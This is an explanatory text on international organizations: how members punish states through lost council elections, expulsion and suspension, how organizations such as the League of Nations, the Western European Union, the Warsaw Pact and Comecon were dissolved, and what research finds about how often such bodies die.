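Members can also punish a state by refusing to elect it to an organization's councils. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, when it won 65 votes and needed 66. It has failed in every election since, with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia also tried to return to the Human Rights Council in October 2023 but won only 83 votes, while Albania and Bulgaria took the two seats with 123 and 160.

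This penalty is easier to impose than suspension because it requires no proof of a violation and no two-thirds majority against the state. The ballot is also secret, so small states can vote against a powerful one with less fear of retaliation. Governments can impose the penalty again at every election, and Russia's falling count suggests that they are still willing to do so.

But losing an election takes away much less than suspension does. Russia can still speak and vote in the OPCW's plenary. A lost election also comes with no conditions, so a government cannot know what it would have to do to win the next one. By contrast, the OPCW had listed what it wanted from Syria.

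### Expulsion from the League and the United Nations

The League of Nations expelled only one member, the Soviet Union, which had invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the Council could expel a state that had broken the Covenant if all the other members represented on the Council agreed. On 14 December, seven Council members voted for expulsion and none voted against. Finland abstained, and the others abstained or were absent.

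The expulsion was therefore valid only if an abstention did not count as disagreement, which was a generous reading of a rule that required unanimity. Nobody was in a position to contest this reading, since the Soviet Union had refused to attend. The expulsion did not help Finland much. The war lasted until March 1940, when Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory, and the Soviet Union did not return to the League.

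The Charter's founders kept expulsion but gave the great powers control over it. Under Article 6, the General Assembly may expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it. Unlike suspension, expulsion does not require earlier enforcement action.

African states tried to use Article 6 against South Africa in 1974, over apartheid and its occupation of Namibia. On 30 October, ten of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to recommend expulsion, and Austria and Costa Rica abstained. Britain, France and the United States voted against, the first time three permanent members had vetoed the same resolution.

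The three governments argued that expulsion would set a bad precedent and leave South Africa freer to ignore the UN. They also had trade and strategic interests in the country, but their argument is worth taking seriously, because a state outside the organization has no membership rights to lose. Supporters of expulsion could reply that South Africa had ignored the UN for more than twenty years as a member.

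### Refusing credentials

The General Assembly then bypassed the veto. Every delegation has to present credentials, documents showing that its government has authorized it to attend, and the Assembly decides whether to accept them. It had rejected South Africa's credentials every year since 1970, but its presidents had treated the rejection as a protest and let the delegates stay. On 12 November 1974 the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the delegates could no longer take part. The United States challenged the ruling, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

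The legal objection to this is strong. The UN's legal counsel advised in 1970 that credentials are a procedural matter. If no rival government is claiming the seat and the papers are in order, he wrote, rejecting them to keep a state out amounts to suspension by a method that the Charter does not provide. Bouteflika's supporters answered that a government chosen by a white minority did not represent South Africa. But many UN members had unelected governments, and the Assembly did not exclude them.

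South Africa remained a member but did not take part in the Assembly for almost twenty years. It returned in June 1994, two months after the first election in which all its adults could vote. It did not have to apply for admission, as it would have after an expulsion. The Assembly later wrote off the contributions South Africa owed for the years of exclusion. Apartheid ended for many reasons, including resistance at home, sanctions and the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to say how much exclusion from the Assembly contributed.

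Yugoslavia's case was different because the state had broken up. By 1992 four of its six republics had declared independence, and the remaining two, Serbia and Montenegro, claimed the old country's seat. On 19 September the Security Council decided by 12 votes to none, with China, India and Zimbabwe abstaining, that they could not automatically continue its membership. Three days later the Assembly agreed by 127 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions. It told the new Yugoslavia to apply for admission and to stay out of the Assembly's work in the meantime.

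Russia had some sympathy for Serbia but did not use its veto, because the members had avoided expelling Yugoslavia. The UN's lawyers then explained that the resolution had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. Its nameplate and the old flag stayed, and its mission in New York kept working. Yugoslavia applied for membership after Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000, and joined as a new member on 1 November.

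The compromise avoided conflict at the UN but caused legal problems at the International Court of Justice. Yugoslavia sued NATO countries in 1999 over their bombing campaign, and the Court ruled in 2004 that it could not hear the case because Yugoslavia had not been a UN member when it sued. Yet in 2007 the Court decided Bosnia's 1993 genocide case against Serbia, holding that an earlier judgment had already settled its jurisdiction. Together, the rulings meant that Serbia could not bring cases during the same eight years in which other states could sue it.

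### Russia and the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the full invasion of Ukraine began. On 15 March its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, voted 216 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that Russia could no longer be a member. Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day.

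Under the organization's statute, Russia's withdrawal would have taken effect at the end of the year. But on 16 March the Committee of Ministers, in which each government has a seat, decided that Russia's membership ended that day. Both sides could therefore claim to have made the decision, and Russia lost the nine and a half months in which it could have changed its mind.

Russia's expulsion also left ordinary Russians with less protection from their government. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, hears complaints from individuals against their own governments. It can judge only what Russia did up to 16 September 2022, when more than 17,000 complaints against Russia were pending, and Russia stopped carrying out its judgments. This loss of protection is the main drawback of expelling a state from such a body, although Russia had complied poorly with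 many judgments even as a member.

The Council of Europe had earlier tried a milder penalty. Its Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped attending and, from 2017, stopped paying its dues, about 7 percent of the budget. In June 2019 the Assembly voted 118 to 62 to change its rules so that the Russians could return, and they came back with full rights while Russia still held Crimea. Russia had in effect penalized the organization by withholding its dues, and it may have learned that it could outlast measures such as the loss of voting rights.

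Greece's military government withdrew from the Council of Europe in December 1969, shortly before the other members were due to vote on suspending Greece for torture and other abuses. The government fell in July 1974, and Greece rejoined in November. As in South Africa, the change of government came first, and the organization contributed mainly by making clear which kind of government could hold the seat.

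### Suspension after a coup

African organizations have used suspension more regularly than the UN has. Under Article 30 of the African Union's founding act, a government that takes power by unconstitutional means may not take part in the Union's activities. The Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council applies the rule and usually decides by consensus. Between 2020 and 2023 it suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon after coups.

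Some suspended states have done roughly what the Union wanted. Soldiers in Niger took power in February 2010, held elections and handed over to an elected president in April 2011. The Union suspended Sudan in June 2019, after security forces killed protesters, and readmitted it three months later when a civilian-led government took office, but the army seized power again in 2021.

In other cases, coup leaders became civilians and stayed in power. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi led the coup in Egypt in 2013 and won the presidential election the next year. Brice Oligui Nguema led the coup in Gabon in 2023 and won the presidential election in 2025. The African Union readmitted both countries within weeks of the vote, although its charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore civilian rule. It did not suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the son of the president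 who had just died. A military government can reasonably expect to be readmitted after an election even if its own leader wins.

The West African bloc ECOWAS also suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after their coups, but it went much further, and all three left. In January 2022 it closed its members' borders with Mali and froze Malian state assets. It lifted these measures that July after the military promised elections by early 2024, which did not take place. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions and threatened to invade.

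The three governments announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving at once. They accused ECOWAS of acting under foreign influence and of failing to help them against jihadists. Less than a month later, ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, but the three did not change their decision. The bloc's treaty required a year's notice, so their exit took effect on 29 January 2025. By July 2025 each of the military governments had given itself about five more years in power.

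The African Union had suspended the same three countries for the same coups, but they did not leave it. Unlike ECOWAS, it had not closed their borders or threatened to send troops. This suggests that the sanctions and the threat of force drove them out of ECOWAS more than suspension did, though they also had less reason to resent a distant continental body than neighbours who could invade.

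## Who can dissolve an international organization, and how is it done?

Only the members of an international organization can dissolve it, and the constituent instrument determines how many of them must agree. Some treaties allow dissolution by majority vote. Where a treaty does not address dissolution, the agreement of every member is the safest legal basis, although plenary bodies have also dissolved organizations by votes that their treaties did not provide for. Liquidation usually takes longer than the decision to dissolve. The League of Nations Assembly held its final session over eleven days in April 1946, and the League's staff then needed eighteen months to wind up its affairs.

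### Treaties with a dissolution clause

The World Bank's founding agreement lets its governors, one for each member country, end its operations. More than half of the governors must vote for closure, and together they must hold more than half of the total voting power. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes, so it could neither close the Bank alone nor prevent closure if enough other members supported it.

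The International Tropical Timber Organization's members are divided into timber producers and consumers. Its council can end the organization's treaty with two-thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60 percent of those cast by consumers, so neither group can close the organization against the other's wishes. The council may continue for up to 18 months afterwards to settle the accounts.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has a stricter rule. All its members must agree to dissolve it, although it also dissolves automatically if fewer than five remain. Its convention divides any surplus according to what each member has paid in over the years, and any deficit according to current dues. Under this rule, a member that paid a tenth of the invented Volcano Organization's dues would have owed $300,000 of the liquidators' $3 million shortfall, and the creditors would not have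 had to wait for the members to negotiate.

A treaty can also set its own end date. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, expired on 23 July 2002 after fifty years. The Community's assets went to a fund for coal and steel research.

### Treaties without one

The UN Charter and the constitutions of the WHO and UNESCO have no dissolution clause. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, the parties can end such a treaty at any time if all of them consent. They can also replace it under Article 59, which treats a treaty as ended when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either they intend the new one to govern or the two are too incompatible to apply together. Because both rules require every party to agree, a single state can keep the old treaty formally in force by refusing.

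When the WHO's founders replaced the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, they planned for the possibility that some parties to the Office's 1907 agreement would not agree to end it. Their 1946 protocol provided for the WHO to take over the Office's work. If some parties had not agreed to end the agreement by 15 November 1949, the last date for notice before it renewed itself, all the signatories would give notice that they were leaving. The agreement ended on 15 November 1950, long after the WHO had taken over the work.

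Members can also close an organization but keep its treaty in force. In 1975 the members of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an anti-communist alliance, decided to phase it out, and its headquarters in Bangkok closed on 30 June 1977. They never ended the Manila Pact of 1954, the alliance's founding treaty, and the United States still counts it among its defence treaties. Members can instead sell the organization's business, as those of the satellite operator Intelsat did in 2001.

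In its 1966 commentary, the International Law Commission held that disuse can end a treaty only if the parties have consented to abandon it, though lawyers can infer that consent from their conduct. Consent is hard to prove while any member still sends a delegate or pays dues, so a body can go on for years without any real work. The UN Trusteeship Council, for example, still meets although it has had no territory to supervise since 1994 (Dungy 2025, *Dungy on Mumby, 'Dismantling the League of Nations'*).

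### Can the plenary do it alone?

If two-thirds of the WHO's members voted in the Assembly to close the organization and the rest objected, supporters could argue that the Assembly already decides the budget, the programmes and the choice of director-general, so a power to wind up the organization is implied. They could also cite past closures, such as that of the International Refugee Organization, which resettled people displaced by the Second World War and closed in 1952 after a decision of its plenary. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, attribute its end to disappearing demand, as its members had little more for it to do. They count 140 dead organizations among 534 created since 1815, though much of this practice involved no dispute.

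The main legal objection to an implied power of dissolution is that an organization has implied powers only to help it reach its objectives, and it does not need to abolish itself for that. The rules on amendment provide another objection. Two-thirds of the WHO's members must formally accept a change to even one article of its constitution, often after a vote in their own parliaments, so it would be odd if delegates in Geneva could end the whole constitution by an easier procedure.

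The objection based on the amendment rules is more persuasive, but those rules may also allow members to close an organization without unanimity. They could use the amendment procedure to add a dissolution clause and then apply it. A minority that opposed this would have little ground for complaint, because it accepted when it joined that such amendments could bind it. Lawyers could still object that a power to amend a treaty assumes that the treaty will continue.

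The League of Nations is the best-known precedent for a plenary's power to dissolve an organization, but it is weaker than it looks. Its Covenant had no dissolution clause, so the Assembly relied on Article 3, which let it deal with "any matter within the sphere of action of the League". Closing the League fits those words rather awkwardly. The Covenant also required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, and the roll call in *Liquidation of League of Nations Functions* (Myers 1948) shows 34 states voting for dissolution and none against.

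Ten other members missed the vote. Three of them, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, had lost their independence to the Soviet Union in 1940. Myers, a lawyer at the US State Department, cited a Roman legal maxim that obligations made by consent end when the parties wish the opposite. On this view, the members ended the League by agreement, and the Assembly was just the place where they met. The ten absent members had not expressly agreed, but none of them seems to have contested the result, so nobody had to decide whether their silence counted as consent.

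The Assembly went further with the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court. Some parties to the Court's statute were not League members, and delegates privately discussed whether the Assembly could dissolve the Court without them. Knowles and Laking (1946), in *Report of the New Zealand Delegates on the Adjourned 20th Session*, wrote that the facts and the "general desire to make a tidy job" outweighed these legal arguments. All the judges had resigned and the new court was already working. A plenary can evidently exceed its powers without consequence when no state has a reason to complain, but a majority facing determined opponents could not rely on this.

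### How the League of Nations closed

The League's members arranged its succession before they voted to end it. Most of them had joined the United Nations by the time the League's Assembly met, and Dijkstra and Debre conclude that governments thought a new organization was worth the high cost of replacing the old one. On 18 December 1945 the UN's Preparatory Commission appointed a committee of eight states to negotiate with the Supervisory Commission, which oversaw the League's finances. The two bodies completed a Common Plan for the League's property by 28 January 1946 (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Committee Set Up by the Preparatory Commission*, 1946), and the General Assembly approved it on 12 February.

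The British delegation then drafted resolutions for all the main items on the League's agenda. On 2 April Switzerland received an urgent request to support them, according to the Swiss diplomatic database Dodis (1946). When the Assembly opened six days later, there was little left to dispute. The Assembly took over the Council's powers so that the Council did not have to meet.

Under the resolution of 18 April 1946, the League of Nations ceased to exist from the next day "except for the sole purpose of the liquidation of its affairs". This exception let it keep owning property, signing contracts and collecting debts. The Assembly appointed a nine-member Board of Liquidation, which decided by majority vote and had full power to make agreements for the League. Seán Lester, the last secretary-general, answered to the Board.

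The transfer to the UN was closer to a sale than to a merger, because the League kept its debts. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) reproduces the contract that Lester signed on 19 July. On 1 August the UN took over the League's headquarters in Geneva (the Palais des Nations), its furniture, its library and its archives, and let the liquidators use their old offices free of charge. Under the Common Plan, the UN had no say in the rest of the liquidation and no responsibility for it.

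The League and the UN valued the property at its original cost to the League so that the UN would make neither a profit nor a loss. The total was more than 46 million Swiss francs, according to a guide by the historian Jane Mumby, whose thesis, *The quiet death of the League of Nations, 1945-48* (Mumby, 2022), is about the closure. Knowles and Laking thought the valuation was extremely favourable to the UN, since prices had risen. Governments' gifts to the League, some of them valuable works of art, passed to the UN without charge.

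The UN credited the money to the League's members in its books instead of paying them cash. Each member's credit was based on its share of the League's total income since 1920, minus any arrears. For example, a state that had paid 2 percent of all contributions and still owed 200,000 francs would have a 920,000-franc share of 46 million francs. Its credit would be 720,000 francs, and the other members would divide the 200,000 francs deducted.

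Former members were to receive nothing, however much they had paid before they left. Some delegates wanted an exception for the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled in 1939, but the Assembly found this impracticable and instead recorded its thanks for the Soviet part in defeating fascism. According to the New Zealand Government, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Chile later pressed their claims at the UN. After the League's Assembly had ceased to exist, the members added nine former League members to the list, which reduced New Zealand's credit.

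### Functions, staff and debts

The UN did not automatically take over all the League's work. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) treated clerical, technical and political functions differently. The UN would keep the signed texts of the League's treaties and receive notices under them, because any interruption would harm all the parties. It was willing in principle to continue technical functions once its Economic and Social Council had examined them. It would consider taking on political functions only if the parties to the treaty concerned asked.

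Transferring technical functions under a treaty could also require a new agreement. For example, League bodies had duties under six drug-control agreements, each with its own list of parties, so the UN drew up a protocol that replaced the League's organs with its own. Myers dates the amendments to between October 1947 and February 1948, so the last took effect after the League's staff had gone.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded alongside the League in 1919, survived the League's dissolution. It had its own constitution and members but depended on the League for its funds and building. The resolution dissolving the League gave the ILO its building in Geneva, its share of the money and the League's administrative tribunal, where staff could challenge decisions about their employment. The tribunal now also hears cases from many other organizations.

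All the League's remaining officials had received notice that their jobs would end on 31 July 1946. Most of those who worked on economics, health or drugs became UN officials, often at the same desks, as Mumby describes in her guide. The UN would not accept the League's contracts or its pension fund, so they joined on the UN's terms. One secretary had twenty minutes to decide whether to take a new job, according to Dungy's review of Mumby's book. The League had 397 employees during the final Assembly and twenty at the start of 1947.

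The ILO took over the pensions of staff and of the old court's judges. If the funds ran short, ILO members that had also belonged to the League would pay the difference. This guarantee was sensible because the pensions would be due for decades after the League ended, and the ILO was the only surviving body with a stake in the fund.

In February 1946 the League of Nations' tribunal ruled in favour of thirteen former officials whom the League had dismissed early in the Second World War on worse terms than their contracts allowed. The Assembly refused to pay them, arguing that the tribunal could not set aside an Assembly resolution. An organization that is about to close has less reason to protect its reputation as an employer, and its staff have few other places to sue.

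Collecting the dues was slower. At the end of 1945 members owed more than 32 million francs, about two-thirds of the value of the property the UN was buying. The League had already written off more than 25 million, so Knowles and Laking expected much of the rest to be lost too. But a state that settled its arrears would get its full share of the assets. The 1947 summary *Board of Liquidation* reports that the debt fell from 29.5 million francs at the end of August 1946 to 11.1 million eight months later, when 21 states still owed money. Not all of that 18.4 million was collected, because the Board could accept a smaller sum as full payment.

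The Board met 42 times and dissolved itself on 23 July 1947. Its accounts closed on 31 July, and three officials stayed on until 25 October to distribute the last money, complete the audit and issue the final report. The resolution barred further claims against the League once the Board had dissolved. One tax dispute with the US Treasury was still open. Percy Watterson, who had moved to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, continued it as the League's trustee and wrote the last official letter to members in January 1948.

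Mumby's thesis attributes the long liquidation to a lack of precedent and to short-term planning. Dungy adds that the Board became fixated on tracking down debts, large and small, which gave the remaining officials a series of tedious tasks and prolonged their insecure employment. Even so, the League had a willing buyer, a successor for most of its work and no opponent. An organization without these advantages would probably take longer to liquidate.

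### The mandate that outlived the League

The League's members did not settle the future of the mandates. These were former German colonies and Ottoman territories that the League had entrusted to states, which had to govern them for the benefit of the inhabitants and report to the League every year. South Africa held the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia.

At the League of Nations' last Assembly, the governments that still held mandates promised to keep administering the territories under the same obligations until they had made other arrangements with the UN. New Zealand declared that the League's end would neither reduce its duties to the people of Western Samoa nor increase its rights there. In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the Assembly took note of these promises. It recognized that the League's supervision would end and that the UN Charter contained similar principles,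 but it did not transfer supervision to the UN.

Later that year, South Africa asked the UN to let it annex the territory, and the General Assembly refused. South Africa then argued that the mandate had lapsed with the League, and in 1949 it stopped sending reports. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in a 1950 advisory opinion, reasoning that South Africa's right to govern the territory came from the mandate and would have ended with it. The Court held unanimously that the mandate survived, and by 12 votes to 2 that the UN should now supervise it.

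In October 1966 the General Assembly voted 114 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to declare the mandate terminated because South Africa had broken its terms. South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the Court what this meant for other states. In its Namibia opinion of 21 June 1971, the Court found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave, and by 11 votes to 4 that UN members had to treat its presence as illegal and avoid dealings that implied otherwise.

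The Court treated the mandate as an institution that states had created for the territory's people, with a purpose that did not depend on the League, which had only supervised it. The Charter had preserved the people's existing rights, and the 1946 declarations showed that the governments holding mandates had expected their duties to continue. The Court also reasoned that one side may end an agreement when the other seriously breaks it, even if the text does not include that right.

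Judges Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain and André Gros of France voted against the finding that South Africa had to leave. Fitzmaurice argued that the UN had never inherited the League's role and so could not revoke the mandate. South Africa could also point out that the League's Council had required unanimity, which would have given South Africa a chance to block the decision.

The dissenters had some support in the UN's resolution of February 1946, under which it would take on political functions only when the parties asked. The majority's case that the duties survived is much stronger than its case that the UN took over the power to enforce them. If a state's duties to a people ended whenever the organization supervising them was dissolved, governments could escape those duties by dissolving it. But that doesn't mean the most similar organization automatically becomes the new supervisor,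 and the members of the League could have prevented the dispute with one clear clause.

The opinion had little immediate effect in Namibia, which became independent only in March 1990, but it committed other governments to a legal position that made it harder for them to deal with South Africa over the territory.

### The Western European Union

The Western European Union (WEU) was a defence organization based on the Brussels Treaty of 1948, which its members revised in 1954. In practice, NATO provided most of the defence of WEU members. By 2010 the WEU had ten full members, all of which also belonged to the European Union. Other European states took part as associates or observers, but they were not parties to the treaty and had no vote on whether to dissolve the organization.

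Most of the WEU's work had moved to the EU years earlier. The EU took on crisis management from 2000, and in 2002 it took over the WEU's satellite centre in Spain and its research institute in Paris. The WEU was left with a small secretariat, a parliamentary assembly and the members' promise to defend each other. The EU's Lisbon Treaty, in force from 1 December 2009, contained a similar promise in Article 42(7), which removed the last strong reason for keeping the organization.

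Robert Walter, the British politician who presided over the WEU's assembly, expected the WEU to close "within a year or so", according to AFP's *WEU to be Disbanded* (2010). A week later, on 31 March 2010, a statement by the presidency of the WEU (2010) announced that the ten governments had "collectively decided to end the treaty and thereby close the organisation", as quoted in AFP's *European Cold War defence alliance dissolved* (2010).

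The WEU's treaty had no clause on ending it collectively, but after its first fifty years any party could leave by giving the Belgian government a year's notice. The ten parties could have ended the treaty at once by unanimous consent under Article 54, but they all used the exit clause instead. Lidington (2011), Britain's minister for Europe, told Parliament that a 12-month notice period had followed the ten notices and that the WEU would formally close on 30 June 2011. This gave the secretariat a fixed date and fifteen months to prepare, and no government had to consider whether its parliament would approve a new treaty to end the old one.

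The WEU's remaining duties went to different bodies. The EU's Satellite Centre, formerly part of the WEU, took over staff pensions and some other administrative work, and the ten states continued to bear the cost. The archives went to the national archives of Luxembourg. Nothing directly replaced the parliamentary assembly at first. According to Agence Europe (2010), the governments in their statement encouraged more dialogue between parliaments on defence. In 2012, national parliaments and the European Parliament set up a regular conference on the subject.

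The promise of mutual defence was less secure than the pensions, because the ten governments had replaced a treaty among themselves with a clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, that each would lose by leaving the EU. Britain left in 2020 and lost that protection, and it could no longer rely on the Brussels Treaty instead. The loss was small, because Britain still has NATO's guarantee.

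### The Warsaw Pact and Comecon

The Soviet Union's two main alliances ended within days of each other in 1991. The Warsaw Pact was the military alliance of eastern Europe's communist states, and Comecon was their trade organization, which also included Cuba, Mongolia and Vietnam. Communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe in 1989, and their successors wanted closer ties with the West.

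On 25 February 1991 the foreign and defence ministers of the Warsaw Pact's six remaining members agreed in Budapest to end its military structures, the most important part of the organization, by 31 March. On 1 July the six signed a protocol in Prague that ended the treaty. They dealt with the Soviet troops in separate agreements, and the troops left Hungary and Czechoslovakia in June 1991 and Poland in 1993. There was no successor organization.

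Comecon's nine members signed a protocol in Budapest on 28 June 1991 that would end the organization after ninety days. They had discussed replacing it with a looser economic body but could not agree on one. They closed it before dividing its property, and the Moscow city government took over its headquarters, a tower in the city centre. Two banks that the members had created under separate treaties continued to operate, much as the ILO had after the League ended.

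| Organization | Main decision | Legal end | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 18 April 1946 | 19 April 1946 | Eighteen months of liquidation |
| Warsaw Pact | 25 February 1991 | 1 July 1991 | Soviet troops in Poland until 1993 |
| Comecon | 28 June 1991 | Late September 1991 | Undivided property in Moscow |
| Western European Union | 31 March 2010 | 30 June 2011 | Pensions, paid through an EU agency |

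The speed of the legal decision had little to do with how orderly the closure was. The League ended overnight, but its members had already agreed on what would happen to its buildings and most of its work. The WEU's members had moved its useful parts up to ten years before they voted to close it. Comecon's members decided to dissolve it before settling questions of property and succession, although they were also short of time because the Soviet Union broke up that December.

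### If a large member had refused

Britain was the largest contributor still in the League in 1946. It could have blocked the resolution dissolving the League by voting against it, because the decision needed the agreement of every member present. The other members could then have given notice and left two years later, in April 1948. Until then the League would have kept its headquarters, and the UN would have had to rent it or wait. Britain would have gained almost nothing and ended up paying for an organization with no other members, so it seems to have had little reason to vote against the resolution.

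A refusal would have mattered even less in the WEU. If France, for example, had wanted to keep it, the other nine could still have left after a year's notice, leaving France as the only party to a mutual defence treaty. The nine would then have had to reach an agreement with France on the pensions and archives, which would probably have taken more time than money. Comecon's charter also let members leave on six months' notice.

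The Warsaw Pact's members had renewed the treaty in 1985 for another twenty years, and it had no exit clause for use before then. If the Soviet Union had refused to end it, the other five would have needed another legal ground for leaving. They could have argued under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention that circumstances had changed fundamentally since they joined, but that article is narrow and courts rarely accept the argument. They would more likely have just left, as Albania did in 1968 after the Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet troops on their territory were a much greater obstacle than the treaty.

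In all four cases the other members could have made the organization useless by leaving, whatever the treaty required for dissolution. A state that refuses to agree to dissolution has more power when the organization owns something the other members cannot easily replace. Any member of CERN could block its dissolution, and the rest could not leave and take the particle accelerators with them. A majority clause like the World Bank's prevents one member from blocking dissolution, but it lets a majority close an organization that the minority still depends on.

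## How often do international organizations die, and why?

States have founded more than 500 international organizations since 1815. Estimates of the share that have ended range from a fifth to two-fifths, mainly because researchers disagree about whether an organization dies when its members replace it with another. Small and young organizations die most often. Large ones seldom die and usually survive the loss of a member, although the evidence that they survive such losses is weaker than it looks.

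### What counts as a death

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, followed 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39 percent, had ended by 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She left out bodies that other organizations had created, such as UNICEF, because states usually join those just by belonging to the parent organization. Including them would probably raise the death rate, because earlier research she cites found that they died faster than other organizations between 1981 and 1992.

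She counted 61 organizations that members replaced with a successor, 58 that they formally dissolved and 40 that they merged with another body. Another 48 lapsed, which she inferred from more than ten years without any sign of activity, and four ended when their treaties expired.

Of the 218 deaths, 101 were replacements or mergers, after which the members often went on cooperating under another name. Some researchers therefore leave these cases out. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, count 200 terminated organizations among the 534 in the Correlates of War data, a widely used academic dataset. Dijkstra and Debre count only 140 in the same data, almost certainly because they excluded organizations that continued in another form.

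| Data | Replacements and mergers | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Included | 218 of 561 | 39 percent |
| Correlates of War | Included | 200 of 534 | 37 percent |
| Correlates of War | Excluded | 140 of 534 | 26 percent |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Excluded | 117 of 561 | 21 percent |

Datasets differ even on whether the League of Nations died. The Correlates of War data code it as replaced by the UN, while Dijkstra and Debre recoded it as dead because the UN had a different charter, membership and headquarters. Leaving out replaced organizations gives a better measure of how often states give up on cooperation, while including them better measures how often states get rid of a particular organization, which they may do because they cannot reform it.

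The organizations that died in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years. The average excludes surviving organizations, so it does not show how long a typical organization lasts. Eleven of the 24 organizations in her data that were founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

### Alive on paper

An organization can also keep its name and office while doing almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such organizations "zombies". She studied 67 regional economic organizations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52 percent were alive and functioning, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead, or roughly 35, 25 and 7 organizations.

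Gray judged international organizations by what they did rather than by whether they legally existed. A zombie organization still operates but makes no real progress towards its mandate. Organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and carry out policy with some independence. In a later policy brief, Gray (2026) again judged organizations by their observable behaviour over time instead of their reputation, and divided them into four states of vitality.

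Zombie organizations are hard to distinguish from dead ones. According to Gray, whose example Eilstrup-Sangiovanni repeats, the Arab Maghreb Union, a bloc of five North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre date its last plenary to 2007 and count it as dead, although it still has a secretariat.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organizations that had been inactive for ten years stayed inactive, which supports her cut-off. But she thought it nearly impossible to measure activity for every organization since 1815, so the 38 percent figure applies only to regional economic bodies. The share of zombies among technical agencies, for example, could be quite different.

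### Shocks, size and age

International organizations die more often in some periods than in others. In the 1940s, 29 percent of existing organizations ended, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. African organizations died fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, as colonies became independent. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020) identified such outside shocks as a leading immediate cause of death and found that new, small and less centralized organizations were most at risk.

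The same event can end one international organization while a similar one survives. In November 1936 Nazi Germany withdrew from the international commissions that managed shipping on the Elbe, the Oder and the Rhine. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, but the Rhine commission still operates.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to estimate how an organization's features affect its risk of dying at a given age, provided that it has survived so far. In her main model, each additional member state goes with a risk about 3 percent lower, and ten additional members with a risk about 27 percent lower, other features being equal. If replacements and mergers count as survival, the risk is about 36 percent lower with ten additional members. Under that narrower definition of death, security organizations have about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones, and technical and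 scientific bodies have about half the risk of economic ones.

Her model gives European organizations a risk of death seven times that of global ones, but only with other factors held equal. One of those factors is whether membership is open to all states, which is rare for regional organizations. The raw death rates are much closer, at 41 percent for regional organizations and 28 percent for global ones. The regional differences also stop being statistically significant when replaced organizations count as survivors. European states seem to have been quick to replace their organizations rather than abandon them.

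The risk of death is highest in an organization's first three decades and levels off at about age fifty. Age may matter because governments adapt their own rules and offices to an organization over time. But age may only be a proxy for the number of members, as a comparison from the First World War suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 16 of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914 as casualties of the war, including some that ended in the decade after it. The casualties and survivors were about the same age on average (22 and 23 years), but the survivors averaged 14 members and the casualties 7.

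She also acknowledges that a large membership may be as much a result of doing well as a cause of survival, because successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them.

### Large secretariats

Organizations with flexible rules might live longer because they can adapt. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested this on 150 organizations from the Correlates of War data. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had become part of another body. The paper examined the founding treaties for four kinds of flexibility: a withdrawal or escape clause, a loosely worded mandate, a way to amend or renegotiate the treaty, and majority voting.

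Flexibility overall had no detectable effect on survival, though majority voting was a partial exception. Organizations that used it were at high risk in their early years, but after about a decade they became less likely to die than those that decided by consensus.

The size of the secretariat mattered much more. Organizations with more than 50 staff had a risk of death about 75 to 90 percent lower than smaller ones, depending on the model. Only four large ones in the sample died: the League, Comecon, the Rhineland Commission (which the Allies set up to oversee occupied German territory after the First World War) and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which lost out to UNESCO. When a government turns against an organization, its staff can look for new tasks or donors for it. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded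 other governments to pledge more.

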